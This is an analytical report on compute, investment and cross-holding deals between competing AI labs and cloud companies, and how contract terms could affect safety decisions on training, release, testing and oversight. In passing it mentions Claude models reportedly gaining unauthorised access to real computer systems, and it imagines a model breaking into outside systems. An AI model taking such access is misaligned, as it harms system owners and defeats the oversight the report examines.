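# Compute and investment deals between competing AI companies and their effect on safety decisions

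## What the companies trade and which safety decisions are at stake

The companies that compete to build the most capable AI models also rent each other data centres, sell each other's models and own each other's shares. Each company decides when to train a powerful new model, how to test it and whether to release it. A partner that supplies a company's computers, or owns a tenth of it, might be able to change those decisions, for better or worse.

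Most of the companies are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns and uses the industry's hardware, covers five of them in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

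### Why the labs need so much compute

Compute means the chips, power and data centre capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Labs want more of it because models have so far improved reliably with more computing and data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that OpenAI used 10,000 times as much computing for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, released four years earlier. In an internal document that US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff obtained for *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a cloud company wrote that the quality of results now depended mostly on how much computing a developer could use for training.

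To train a model, thousands of chips work together for months, adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and the compute it needs rises and falls with the number of customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, with training counted as research. It also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs for released models and the rest to experiments and other research.

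Anthropic's spending leans further towards research. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public. Based on that document, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) uses the same document but puts all compute and infrastructure at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9 billion. The totals differ, but serving customers is the smaller part of both.

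The split between training and inference matters for safety because losing compute affects them differently. A lab that postpones a training run can keep serving its customers, perhaps better than before, since it can use the freed chips for inference, but a lab that loses its inference capacity has to turn customers away at once.

Companies describe the size of a data centre by the electric power it draws. One gigawatt, a billion watts, is roughly the average electricity use of the city of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt of server capacity typically costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In its model, owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of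 the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. If the chips stay useful for only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion.

### Why a lab rents from a competitor

Few companies can pay such sums, and most of those that can have already done so. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI also counts Meta and Oracle, and estimates that the five owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They could build their own sites, but a large one takes around two years, and customers they cannot serve now will not wait that long. So they rent, and most of the companies with chips to rent out are also developing their own models.

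Leasing also helps the owner, because chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle. An owner whose models attract fewer users than planned can recover the money by leasing chips to a rival whose models attract more. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, for example, reports that Anthropic was capping its customers' usage when it leased SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026. Musk said SpaceX could spare the site because it had moved its own training to a newer one.

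### Four kinds of tie

Renting capacity is the largest tie by value. One company, the host, rents out capacity in its data centres, and another, the tenant, runs its models there. Many of these contracts contain a firm commitment, or take-or-pay clause, which requires the tenant to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner lists Anthropic's minimums as $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, over terms that run into the 2030s. Anthropic can end these three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. A lab with such contracts can still pause a training run, but doing so does not reduce the minimum payment it owes. Kahn quotes Anthropic telling investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

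Cloud companies also sell the labs' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a catalogue of models from many developers, which their cloud customers can build into their own products. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, built a voice assistant on Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's catalogue, Bedrock. The lab reaches the cloud company's existing customers, and the cloud company typically keeps a share of the revenue. These arrangements can directly affect safety decisions about when to release a model. FTC staff found that at least one partnership in effect barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was on the partner's cloud.

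The companies also trade ownership stakes. A stake that one competitor holds in another is called a cross-holding, and it need not carry votes. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a class of non-voting stock whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Investment agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent of Anthropic and Google to 14.99 percent, though Zinner notes that each investor can waive its own cap. An owner without votes still gains when the rival's value rises. It may also hold rights under separate contracts, such as a right to advance notice of important decisions, which FTC staff found in at least one partnership.

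In the last kind of deal, a chip supplier also funds a lab that uses its hardware. Nvidia, whose processors most labs use, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it a line of financing worth up to $42 billion to pay the rent (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such a supplier usually has no frontier model to protect, but it benefits when labs buy more hardware, and slower development would probably reduce its sales.

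In the partnerships that FTC staff studied, the labs had to spend a large part of the cloud company's investment on that company's own services, which the staff called "circular spending". This lowers the investor's risk. It also makes the size of a deal hard to judge, because the same dollars can appear once as an investment and again as revenue.

Google holds several of these roles at once. It supplies Anthropic with computing, including chips of its own design, and in March 2026 it agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares. It also sells Claude to its cloud customers while developing Gemini, which competes with Claude for the same users. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic are unavailable for Gemini, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported. Google is also a major shareholder in SpaceX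 and rents chips from it, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). Google therefore has a stake in both sides of SpaceX's lease to Anthropic.

### The decisions a partner could affect

A safety decision is a company's choice to train, delay, release, restrict, secure, test or report on a model because of its risks. Its safety governance is the people, company rules, contracts and laws that determine or check these decisions. The table sets out the usual arrangement and, in the last column, one way a business tie could interfere with it. Some of these possibilities may never have happened.

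| Decision | Who normally makes it | Who can check it | How a tie could touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, delay or stop a training run | Management | Board; regulators, where a law requires notice | Payments fall due during a delay |
| Secure the model weights | Management, with the host for its own buildings and machines | Outside auditors; regulators | The weights sit on a rival's hardware |
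| Test for dangerous abilities | The lab's research and safety staff | Outside evaluators | Tests compete with paying customers for chips |
| Release a model | Management, sometimes with the board | Board; outside evaluators; regulators | A sales partner expects the model by a certain date |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Management, and any cloud company that sells it | Board; regulators | Both companies lose revenue |
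| Report test results and incidents | Management | Regulators; outside evaluators | Two companies each hold part of the facts |

Management makes nearly all of these choices, and the checks on it vary in strength. A board can dismiss the chief executive, so it matters who picks the board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. Once the company is public, a single share controlled by the seven founders will carry 50.1 percent of the vote on most other questions. Amazon and Google therefore have almost no formal say as shareholders, and any influence they have must come through their contracts with Anthropic and its dependence on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a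 body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Outside evaluators test models or investigate incidents, usually by agreement with the lab. After Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it said it planned to work with the evaluator METR on an independent review. Such an evaluator depends on the lab for access, and may also need the host's help if the model runs on someone else's machines.

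Regulators can require information that evaluators can only request. In September 2024, Belfield sorted the duties that governments were then beginning to place on AI companies into four groups: giving notice of large training runs, describing security measures, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Some of the American duties rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The grouping is still useful because the third duty falls on whoever owns the data centre, so a company that provides computing to another can have its own obligations concerning what that customer does.

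### Three questions to ask of a deal

Ties between rivals could help or hinder their cooperation on safety. Several proposals to slow AI development depend on rivals agreeing to slow down together. A company that owns part of a competitor recovers some of what it loses when the competitor pulls ahead, so slowing down should cost it less. But a company that supplies computing power to a competitor also earns more when that competitor grows, so the two may share an interest in going faster.

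These deals may weaken oversight. A board or an evaluator is useful only if it can say no, which is harder when refusing would put a contract worth billions at risk. It can also be unclear who is responsible when one company makes a model, another runs it and a third sells it. But a company that hosts another's model may notice things that no regulator is in a position to see.

These deals move control of safety decisions from one company to another if a partner can get a lab to train, release or hold back a model when the lab's own management would have chosen differently. This does not necessarily reduce safety, since a careful compute provider could restrain a careless lab. But the people who answer publicly for a decision may not be the ones who made it.

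Answering these questions for a particular deal takes several steps, starting with how much money is committed and how soon either side can leave, because a clause is hard to interpret without knowing both.

1. Find the deal's terms in the latest filing: the price, the length, the firm commitment and the notice period, which is the time between one party's announcement that it is ending the contract and the end of service.
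2. Read the contract for rights that reach a safety decision, such as a right to suspend service or to receive new models.
3. Measure the leverage, that is, each side's ability to change the other's decision by threatening a loss or offering a gain.
4. Look at what partners did in past disputes over safety, since companies often leave their powers unused.
5. Test the effect on oversight: what the host can see and control when it runs a rival's model, and which of the two companies answers to regulators.
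6. Test the effect on cooperation: whether shared interests make the rivals more willing to slow down, whether competition law lets them agree to it, and how competition authorities have treated similar deals.

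## Finding the deals and checking their terms

Publicly traded American companies must describe their business in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which anyone can search for free in the SEC's EDGAR database. These filings are a better source than press releases because investors can sue over false statements in them and because they usually cover how a deal can end as well as its size.

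A company that plans to sell shares files a registration statement, the S-1, and amends it until it issues a final prospectus. After that it files a report every quarter, and a short notice called an 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as signing a major contract outside its ordinary business. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026).

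The terms changed even in those few weeks. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the first version to $121.3 billion in the second, filed a week later. The October figure is now $6.8 billion too low.

### Looking on both sides of a deal

A partner's filings often contain terms that the lab has not published. In July 2026, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, counted 999 documents on EDGAR since January that named Anthropic, which had itself filed nothing publicly. Most came from investment funds, but SpaceX's prospectus gave the monthly price of its lease to Anthropic, and a notice from the data centre company TeraWulf gave the size and length of another lease. The newsletter compares companies' filings and discloses that it uses Anthropic's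 Claude in its research.

A search for the lab's name misses some deals, because a partner can describe a customer without naming it. After the 10 November amendment, *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and counted eighteen ties. Both sides named each other in only four: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data centre company Nscale. Google's parent, Alphabet, refers to "a private company", and SpaceX's quarterly reports refer to "Customer B". Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but its prospectus leaves Akamai out. The contract is public because Akamai disclosed it.

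Whether a supplier names Anthropic seems to depend mostly on how much the contract matters to the supplier. In Cape Fear Advisors' comparison, every supplier whose contract had a yearly value of at least 39 percent of its revenue named Anthropic in at least one 2026 filing. Alphabet (4.1 percent) and Microsoft (2.1 percent) did not, although Amazon (1.5 percent) did. The biggest hosts can therefore have the least to disclose. A contract worth $121 billion may matter little to Alphabet's shareholders, even though Anthropic depends on it for much of its computing.

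OpenAI is harder to study because it has no public filing of its own. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, about half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. The most recent list showing the size of OpenAI's contracts is AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which adds up signed contracts at face value. Its OpenAI figures deserve less confidence than figures from a prospectus.

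Some deals are known mainly from press reports. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to rent computing capacity from Google, and in August 2025 that Meta had signed a six-year cloud contract with Google worth more than $10 billion. Both reports are good evidence that the deals exist, but they relied on unnamed sources and are poor evidence of the terms.

### The deals as of December 2026

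The table below lists the main deals whose prices appear in a filing or a contract list. The minimum payments come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, which draws on the 2 November amendment. The gigawatt figures for Amazon and Google come from an Anthropic funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an investor in Anthropic, and may not cover exactly the same contracts as the prices beside them. Microsoft's investment comes from a list of funding rounds in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the terms of SpaceX's contract with Google come from Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. A dash means that the sources in the last column do not give the term.

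| Host or investor | Tenant | Capacity | Price | Term | Notice period | Shareholding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | 5 GW, with Broadcom | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None; Anthropic can leave only over an uncorrected breach | Non-voting shares in Anthropic, capped at 14.99% | Sean; GIC; Zinner |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Up to 5 GW | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | None; Anthropic can leave only over an uncorrected breach | Non-voting shares in Anthropic, capped at 12%, plus convertible notes | Sean; GIC; Cape Fear Advisors |
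| Microsoft | Anthropic | – | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | None; Anthropic can leave over a breach or cancel undelivered parts | Agreed to invest up to $5 billion | Sean; *Anthropic IPO Preview* |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | About 325,000 chips in June 2026 | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery; up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days, from January and March 2027 | – | Cape Fear Advisors |
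| SpaceX | Google | About 110,000 chips | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days, after 31 December 2026 | Google owns SpaceX shares | Cape Fear Advisors; Cape Fear Advisors |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | – | $250 billion | – | – | Microsoft owns part of OpenAI | AIStockWire; Cape Fear Advisors |
| Oracle | OpenAI | – | About $300 billion | – | – | – | AIStockWire |
| Amazon | OpenAI | – | About $138 billion | – | – | – | AIStockWire |

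The $138 billion price of Amazon's contract with OpenAI is calculated by subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from the $248 billion that AIStockWire counts for Amazon across the two labs.

The caps in the shareholding column do not limit what an investor stands to gain. Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors: $92.5 billion in non-voting preferred shares and $146.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. At the newsletter's estimated values per share, that is about 3.5 billion shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion and $83 a share, Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so Amazon's financial interest is roughly a fifth of the company, well above its 12 percent cap. The cap is one reason some of the notes have not been converted, since converting them would have taken Amazon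 past it.

*SpaceX, Adding It Up* also notes that Donald Harrison, a Google executive, has been on SpaceX's board since February 2015. SpaceX disclosed his seat in the related-persons section of its prospectus and disclosed the Google contract two weeks later in a separate document, so a reader had to read both documents to learn of the two ties.

### What a commitment total includes

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments in the autumn of 2026 ranged from $517 billion to $895 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave the lowest total and came out before Anthropic's October filing. Forlini added up the commitments in that filing and got $542 billion to $567 billion. AIStockWire reported $671.5 billion in mid-November. The highest total, $895.4 billion, is Anthropic's own figure from its 2 November amendment. It covers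 purchase commitments and leases signed by that date, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure.

Anthropic's own total includes money it may never have to pay. The minimums it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft are firm commitments and come to $276.2 billion, or 31 percent of the total. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference (a "true-up"). Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that another $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be cancelled. Some of the suppliers involved still have to raise money, find a building or get a permit. For instance, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its site.

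Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and only $4.3 billion of that is conditional. Almost all of the conditional commitments are due after September 2027. The $69.8 billion is therefore more useful than the $895.4 billion for studying next year's safety decisions.

"Up to" in a deal's stated value means the maximum. When a contract has a fixed monthly price and a notice period, the firm commitment is roughly the monthly price multiplied by the number of months before the earliest possible exit. SpaceX's contract with Google, for example, is worth about $30 billion over its full term, at $920 million a month for 33 months. But either company can give 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, so Google could leave after about six months, having paid about $5.5 billion. Reports that give only the $30 billion figure overstate the firm commitment more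 than fivefold.

Deals also announce computing capacity, which usually exceeds what exists. The ten gigawatts that Anthropic announced with Amazon, Google and Broadcom are about five times the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The chip maker AMD has announced up to two gigawatts for Anthropic, with the first due in the first half of 2027. Delays are common enough that the contracts provide for them. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was running late. Anthropic may cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered.

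SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver Google's 110,000 chips. If it missed that date by more than a month, Google could cancel the contract or take fewer chips for a lower fee. Cape Fear Advisors reasoned in July that SpaceX had probably not yet built the capacity, since an owner with 110,000 chips already running would have charged the full price at once instead of waiting until October. The same inference is useful to try on other deals, because a reduced fee in the early months often means that the host is still installing the machines.

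### When an investment is not cash

Some supplier financing never reaches a lab as cash. The clearest case is Broadcom's $42 billion financing line for Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found a clause under which Broadcom pays out none of it in cash. Instead, Anthropic can promise to pay the rent on its chips later, and interest of 9 percent a year is added to the debt. A news report of a "$42 billion investment" would describe this badly, because Broadcom is letting Anthropic rent chips on credit.

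Amazon and Google have also paid cash. Google bought $10 billion of shares, and according to Zinner, Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same stock in the spring of 2026. Each also offered more, subject to conditions. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. Google's further $20 billion depends on revenue targets and on certain compute contracts with other companies, and Anthropic had drawn none of it by the end of June. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Prices Nasdaq IPO at $83 for $1.5T Valuation* (2026) mentions another $26 billion from compute partners alongside the share sale. Basis Desk publishes AI-generated articles, so that figure needs to be checked against the final prospectus.

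These sums can be sorted by what the lab must do to get the money and what it can spend it on. Google paid Anthropic $10 billion for shares, and Anthropic could spend that money on salaries or safety research. Broadcom's notes can pay only for Broadcom's chips. The sum of an investment and a purchase commitment with the same company is also not the size of the deal, because of the circular spending that FTC staff described.

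Anthropic still owes Amazon $6.2 billion in principal on older loans, without interest. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements, which include payments for Claude, instead of receiving a cash repayment.

### SpaceX and Anthropic: one deal in several filings

Anthropic announced its lease from SpaceX on 6 May 2026. The announcement gave the capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips at one site, Colossus 1, but not the price, the length of the lease or how either company could end it. SpaceX published its S-1 two weeks later, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage containing these terms. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's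 *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated the total in its headline from the monthly fee.

Elon Musk then gave a different account. On 28 May he wrote on X that the deal was a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He added that SpaceX might need the computers back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes a later post in which he said the deal might end or be renewed at a higher or lower price.

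SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, partly reconciles the two accounts. It adds an initial period of three months before the 90 days' notice, for a total of about 180 days, and raises the stated capacity to about 325,000 chips at two sites. In July, Cape Fear Advisors counted the 90 days from the signing of the contract and put the firm commitment at no more than $3.8 billion. Including the initial three months raises that limit to about $7.5 billion, less the discount for May and June.

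Anthropic's October S-1 described a much larger deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings.

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 |
| Most that Anthropic would pay | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
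| End of the full term | May 2029 | "Into 2029" |
| Earliest notice by either side | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Earliest end of service | Early November 2026 | About April and the end of May 2027 |

The two companies had amended the contracts between May and October. The monthly price rose about two and a half times, and both sides gave up the right to end the contracts before early 2027. This was a change for SpaceX, because Musk had wanted the short term in case the company needed its chips. The increase could reflect more chips, newer chips or a higher price per chip. Prices per chip vary widely, with Anthropic paying about $3,850 a month under the June terms and Google agreeing to about $8,400.

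The contracts may also now run past May 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that, at $3.1 billion a month from December, Anthropic's payments would reach the $120.5 billion ceiling only in the second half of that year. If the end date has not changed, the ceiling is higher than the companies expect to need.

The firm commitment is again much smaller than the headline figure of $120.5 billion. If either side gives notice as early as it can, Anthropic will pay the full rate from December until some time between April and the end of May 2027. That comes to between $12 billion and $19 billion, or at most about a sixth of the headline figure, depending on how the $3.1 billion is split between the agreements. Cape Fear Advisors read the 2 November amendment and found the same monthly price and notice dates as in October.

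SpaceX's revenue offers a check on the buyer's figures. Its third-quarter report shows that Customer B supplied 34.5 percent of revenue, or $5.03 billion, up from 19.5 percent in the second quarter. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. The revenue averages $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and October prices and consistent with SpaceX still adding capacity. Anthropic told investors that it had used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter, at a cost well above that of its multi-year contracts, but it did not name the supplier. The two totals match closely, though they could include different things.

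### Why the contracts are not public

SEC rules require a company to file its most important contracts as public exhibits. Contracts made in the ordinary course of business are exempt, with a few exceptions, including contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent".

On 29 May 2026, two weeks before SpaceX went public, SEC staff asked the company whether it had considered filing the agreement under which Anthropic was to pay it $1.25 billion a month. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) counts 56 comments in the staff's first letter to SpaceX alone, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of share offerings. The SEC released the correspondence on 13 July, a month after the shares began trading, so the first investors bought without seeing it.

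SpaceX's lawyers answered on 1 June that renting out computers was part of the company's ordinary business and that SpaceX did not depend on Anthropic. They argued that if the agreements ended, SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to someone else, because frontier compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. They also said either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which they called inconsistent with substantial dependence. SpaceX went public on 12 June without filing the contracts.

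The scarcity argument was fair, since SpaceX signed Google at more than twice the price per chip four days after the letter. The argument from the notice period is now weaker. In October neither side could give notice for months, and at full delivery Anthropic will pay about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue. SpaceX could still reply that it doesn't depend on a customer it can replace, but finding a new customer for that much capacity would take time, and losing a third of its revenue in the meantime would surely hurt the company.

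By classifying the contracts as ordinary, SpaceX avoids having to announce changes to them as well as having to publish their text. In July Cape Fear Advisors predicted that any important change to the Anthropic deal would show up in an 8-K. By the end of October the deal had more than doubled, and SpaceX had filed ten 8-Ks since its prospectus. The only one reporting a major new agreement concerned a merger with the software company Cursor. The 8-K rule, like the exhibit rule, exempts ordinary contracts, so SpaceX didn't have to announce the change if its view of the contracts was right. For the same reason, SpaceX could give Anthropic notice in January 2027 without filing an 8-K. The public might learn of it from Anthropic, from a post by Musk or from a quarterly report weeks later.

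Anthropic's filings fill only some of the gaps. Its S-1 came with 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom and a lease for chips. Rijo's list of the exhibits contains no cloud contract with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX. Anthropic also redacted parts of the documents it filed, including the price of each block of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's. SEC rules allow companies to redact details they treat as confidential and not material.

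Outsiders can therefore reconstruct the prices and dates of SpaceX's lease fairly well, but they have only summaries of the rights under it. For example, SpaceX told investors that its arrangements permit "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed". This may refer only to the 90-day exit, or SpaceX may have a faster way to take the chips back. Which it is would determine how long Anthropic had to move Claude elsewhere, and that bears directly on safety decisions.

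## Reading the rights that reach safety decisions

An ordinary commercial term can affect a safety decision without mentioning safety. For example, a lab that has promised to release every model on a partner's cloud the same day as on its own service cannot try the model on its own users first. Most of these contracts are secret, but a government agency has read some of the older ones, and the companies have described parts of others.

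### What the FTC study covered

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to produce documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers for a study even when it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied documents until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025.

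The orders covered the contracts and side letters, the reasons for each deal and the analyses prepared for senior managers. One request concerned how far each company influenced its partner's decisions to launch, develop or discontinue products, to grant access to them and to hire staff. These include some safety decisions, since releasing a model is a product launch. But no request dealt specifically with safety tests, the security of model weights or the power to suspend service.

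Staff thought it worth watching whether the partnerships leave other developers short of chips and engineers, make it harder for a lab to change cloud companies, or give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. Staff did not decide whether any of this harmed competition or broke the law. They wrote that doing so would require evidence from companies outside the study.

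The report is hard to apply to a particular contract. To protect confidential information, staff attributed many findings to "at least one" partnership, so a reader often cannot tell whether a right belongs to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. They also redacted many details. In one place they wrote that a partnership gave the cloud company input on a subject but redacted the subject, which might be chip design or model releases. The documents also predate the large contracts of 2025 and 2026. The study is therefore good evidence that certain rights exist in this industry, but it doesn't reliably show who holds them now.

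### Termination, suspension and acceptable use

A host that can end a contract without giving a reason can end it over a safety dispute. It might consider the tenant's model dangerous or want the chips for its own models. Either way, the tenant has to find other capacity within the notice period or do less with the chips it has left. The tenant may well move chips away from research, including safety research, to keep serving customers.

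A right to suspend service works faster. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets Amazon suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to others or could make Amazon liable. A frontier lab negotiates its own contract, which may give the host narrower powers. Suspension would be valuable in an emergency, such as a model breaking into outside systems while its developer hesitates, but it could also take away the machines the lab needs to find out what went wrong.

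Acceptable-use rules list what customers may not do on a host's computers, and contracts commonly let the host suspend customers who break them. The rules usually forbid attacks on other systems, a ban aimed at criminals. A lab that tests whether its model can hack therefore needs an exemption, or at least a clear understanding with the host. Otherwise, the host could use the ban to stop a safety test.

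A lab's own usage rules affect its decision to restrict a model. Cape Fear Advisors noted Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Based on the quarterly figures in the same analysis, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. When a lab bans a customer who came through a partner's cloud, both companies can lose money. The relevant contract term is the one that determines whether the lab can impose the ban alone or the cloud company has a say or a right to delay it.

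### Exclusivity, first refusal and parity

An exclusivity clause requires a lab to use one host, or to sell through one. It can delay a training run, because the lab has to wait until that host has enough chips. It can also affect security, because a lab that wants to move its model weights to a better-protected site may need permission.

A right of first refusal is milder because the lab can look for capacity elsewhere, but it must offer its partner the contract before signing with another company. This takes time, and the partner learns how much capacity the lab wants and when, which can reveal a training plan months in advance. A partner that is also a rival may then speed up its own work.

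Parity clauses can affect when a lab releases a model. One cloud company told FTC staff that it had sought parity in features, pricing, marketing, salespeople's pay, and the timing of new models and updates. It called timing its "core ask". At least one lab accepted a clause of this kind.

A cautious lab might prefer to release a model to its own subscribers first, because it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model within minutes. A parity clause would require the lab to release it at the same time on the partner's cloud, where the lab may see less of what customers do. The clause could also slow a release, because both companies have to be ready. Which effect is stronger probably depends on which company is in more of a hurry.

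### Access to models, research and revenue

Multiple partnerships in the FTC study gave the cloud company access to the lab's core technology, such as models, training methods and source code. Some also gave it the right to test or sell that technology. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. A company in the study called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

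Each additional company that holds a lab's model weights or methods is another place from which someone can steal them. Sharing them also weakens a decision to pause, since the partner may be able to carry on with what it already has. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". But a partner with early access can also run its own safety tests before it sells the model, and might find something that the lab missed.

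A cloud company that receives a share of a lab's sales loses money when the lab delays, restricts or withdraws a model. Revenue sharing therefore gives the company a motive to oppose those decisions, but not the power to block them. That motive matters when the company also has a right it can use, such as the right to suspend service or to hear about decisions early.

### Consultation and board seats

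At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab's executives, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff cautioned that companies had used these rights to varying degrees and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a lab's daily work.

A right to advance notice can affect nearly any decision in which timing matters. A partner that hears of a planned delay can argue against it before it is announced, while the lab can still change course without embarrassment. The same right would let a worried partner object to a rushed launch. Consultation leaves little public record, so outsiders who see a lab change its plans can rarely tell whether a partner asked it to.

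A board seat is stronger, since directors choose the chief executive and can vote on any release brought to the board. A board observer attends meetings but can't vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until 2024, when it gave up the role amid questions from competition authorities. Its spokesperson said that Microsoft would keep receiving information and that the two companies would meet regularly, partly to discuss safety and security. Microsoft may therefore have kept getting much of the information it had received as an observer.

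The two companies also shared a director, Reid Hoffman, for more than three years. A director of two companies owes duties to both. If one company wants to delay a model that the other is waiting to sell, the director has a conflict and would normally have to stay out of the decision.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

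This was a kind of safety measure, because it let a nonprofit board keep the most powerful system from a commercial partner. But it also gave a technical judgement very large commercial consequences. Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion by late 2024, had reason to dispute any declaration, while OpenAI had reason to make one early or threaten to.

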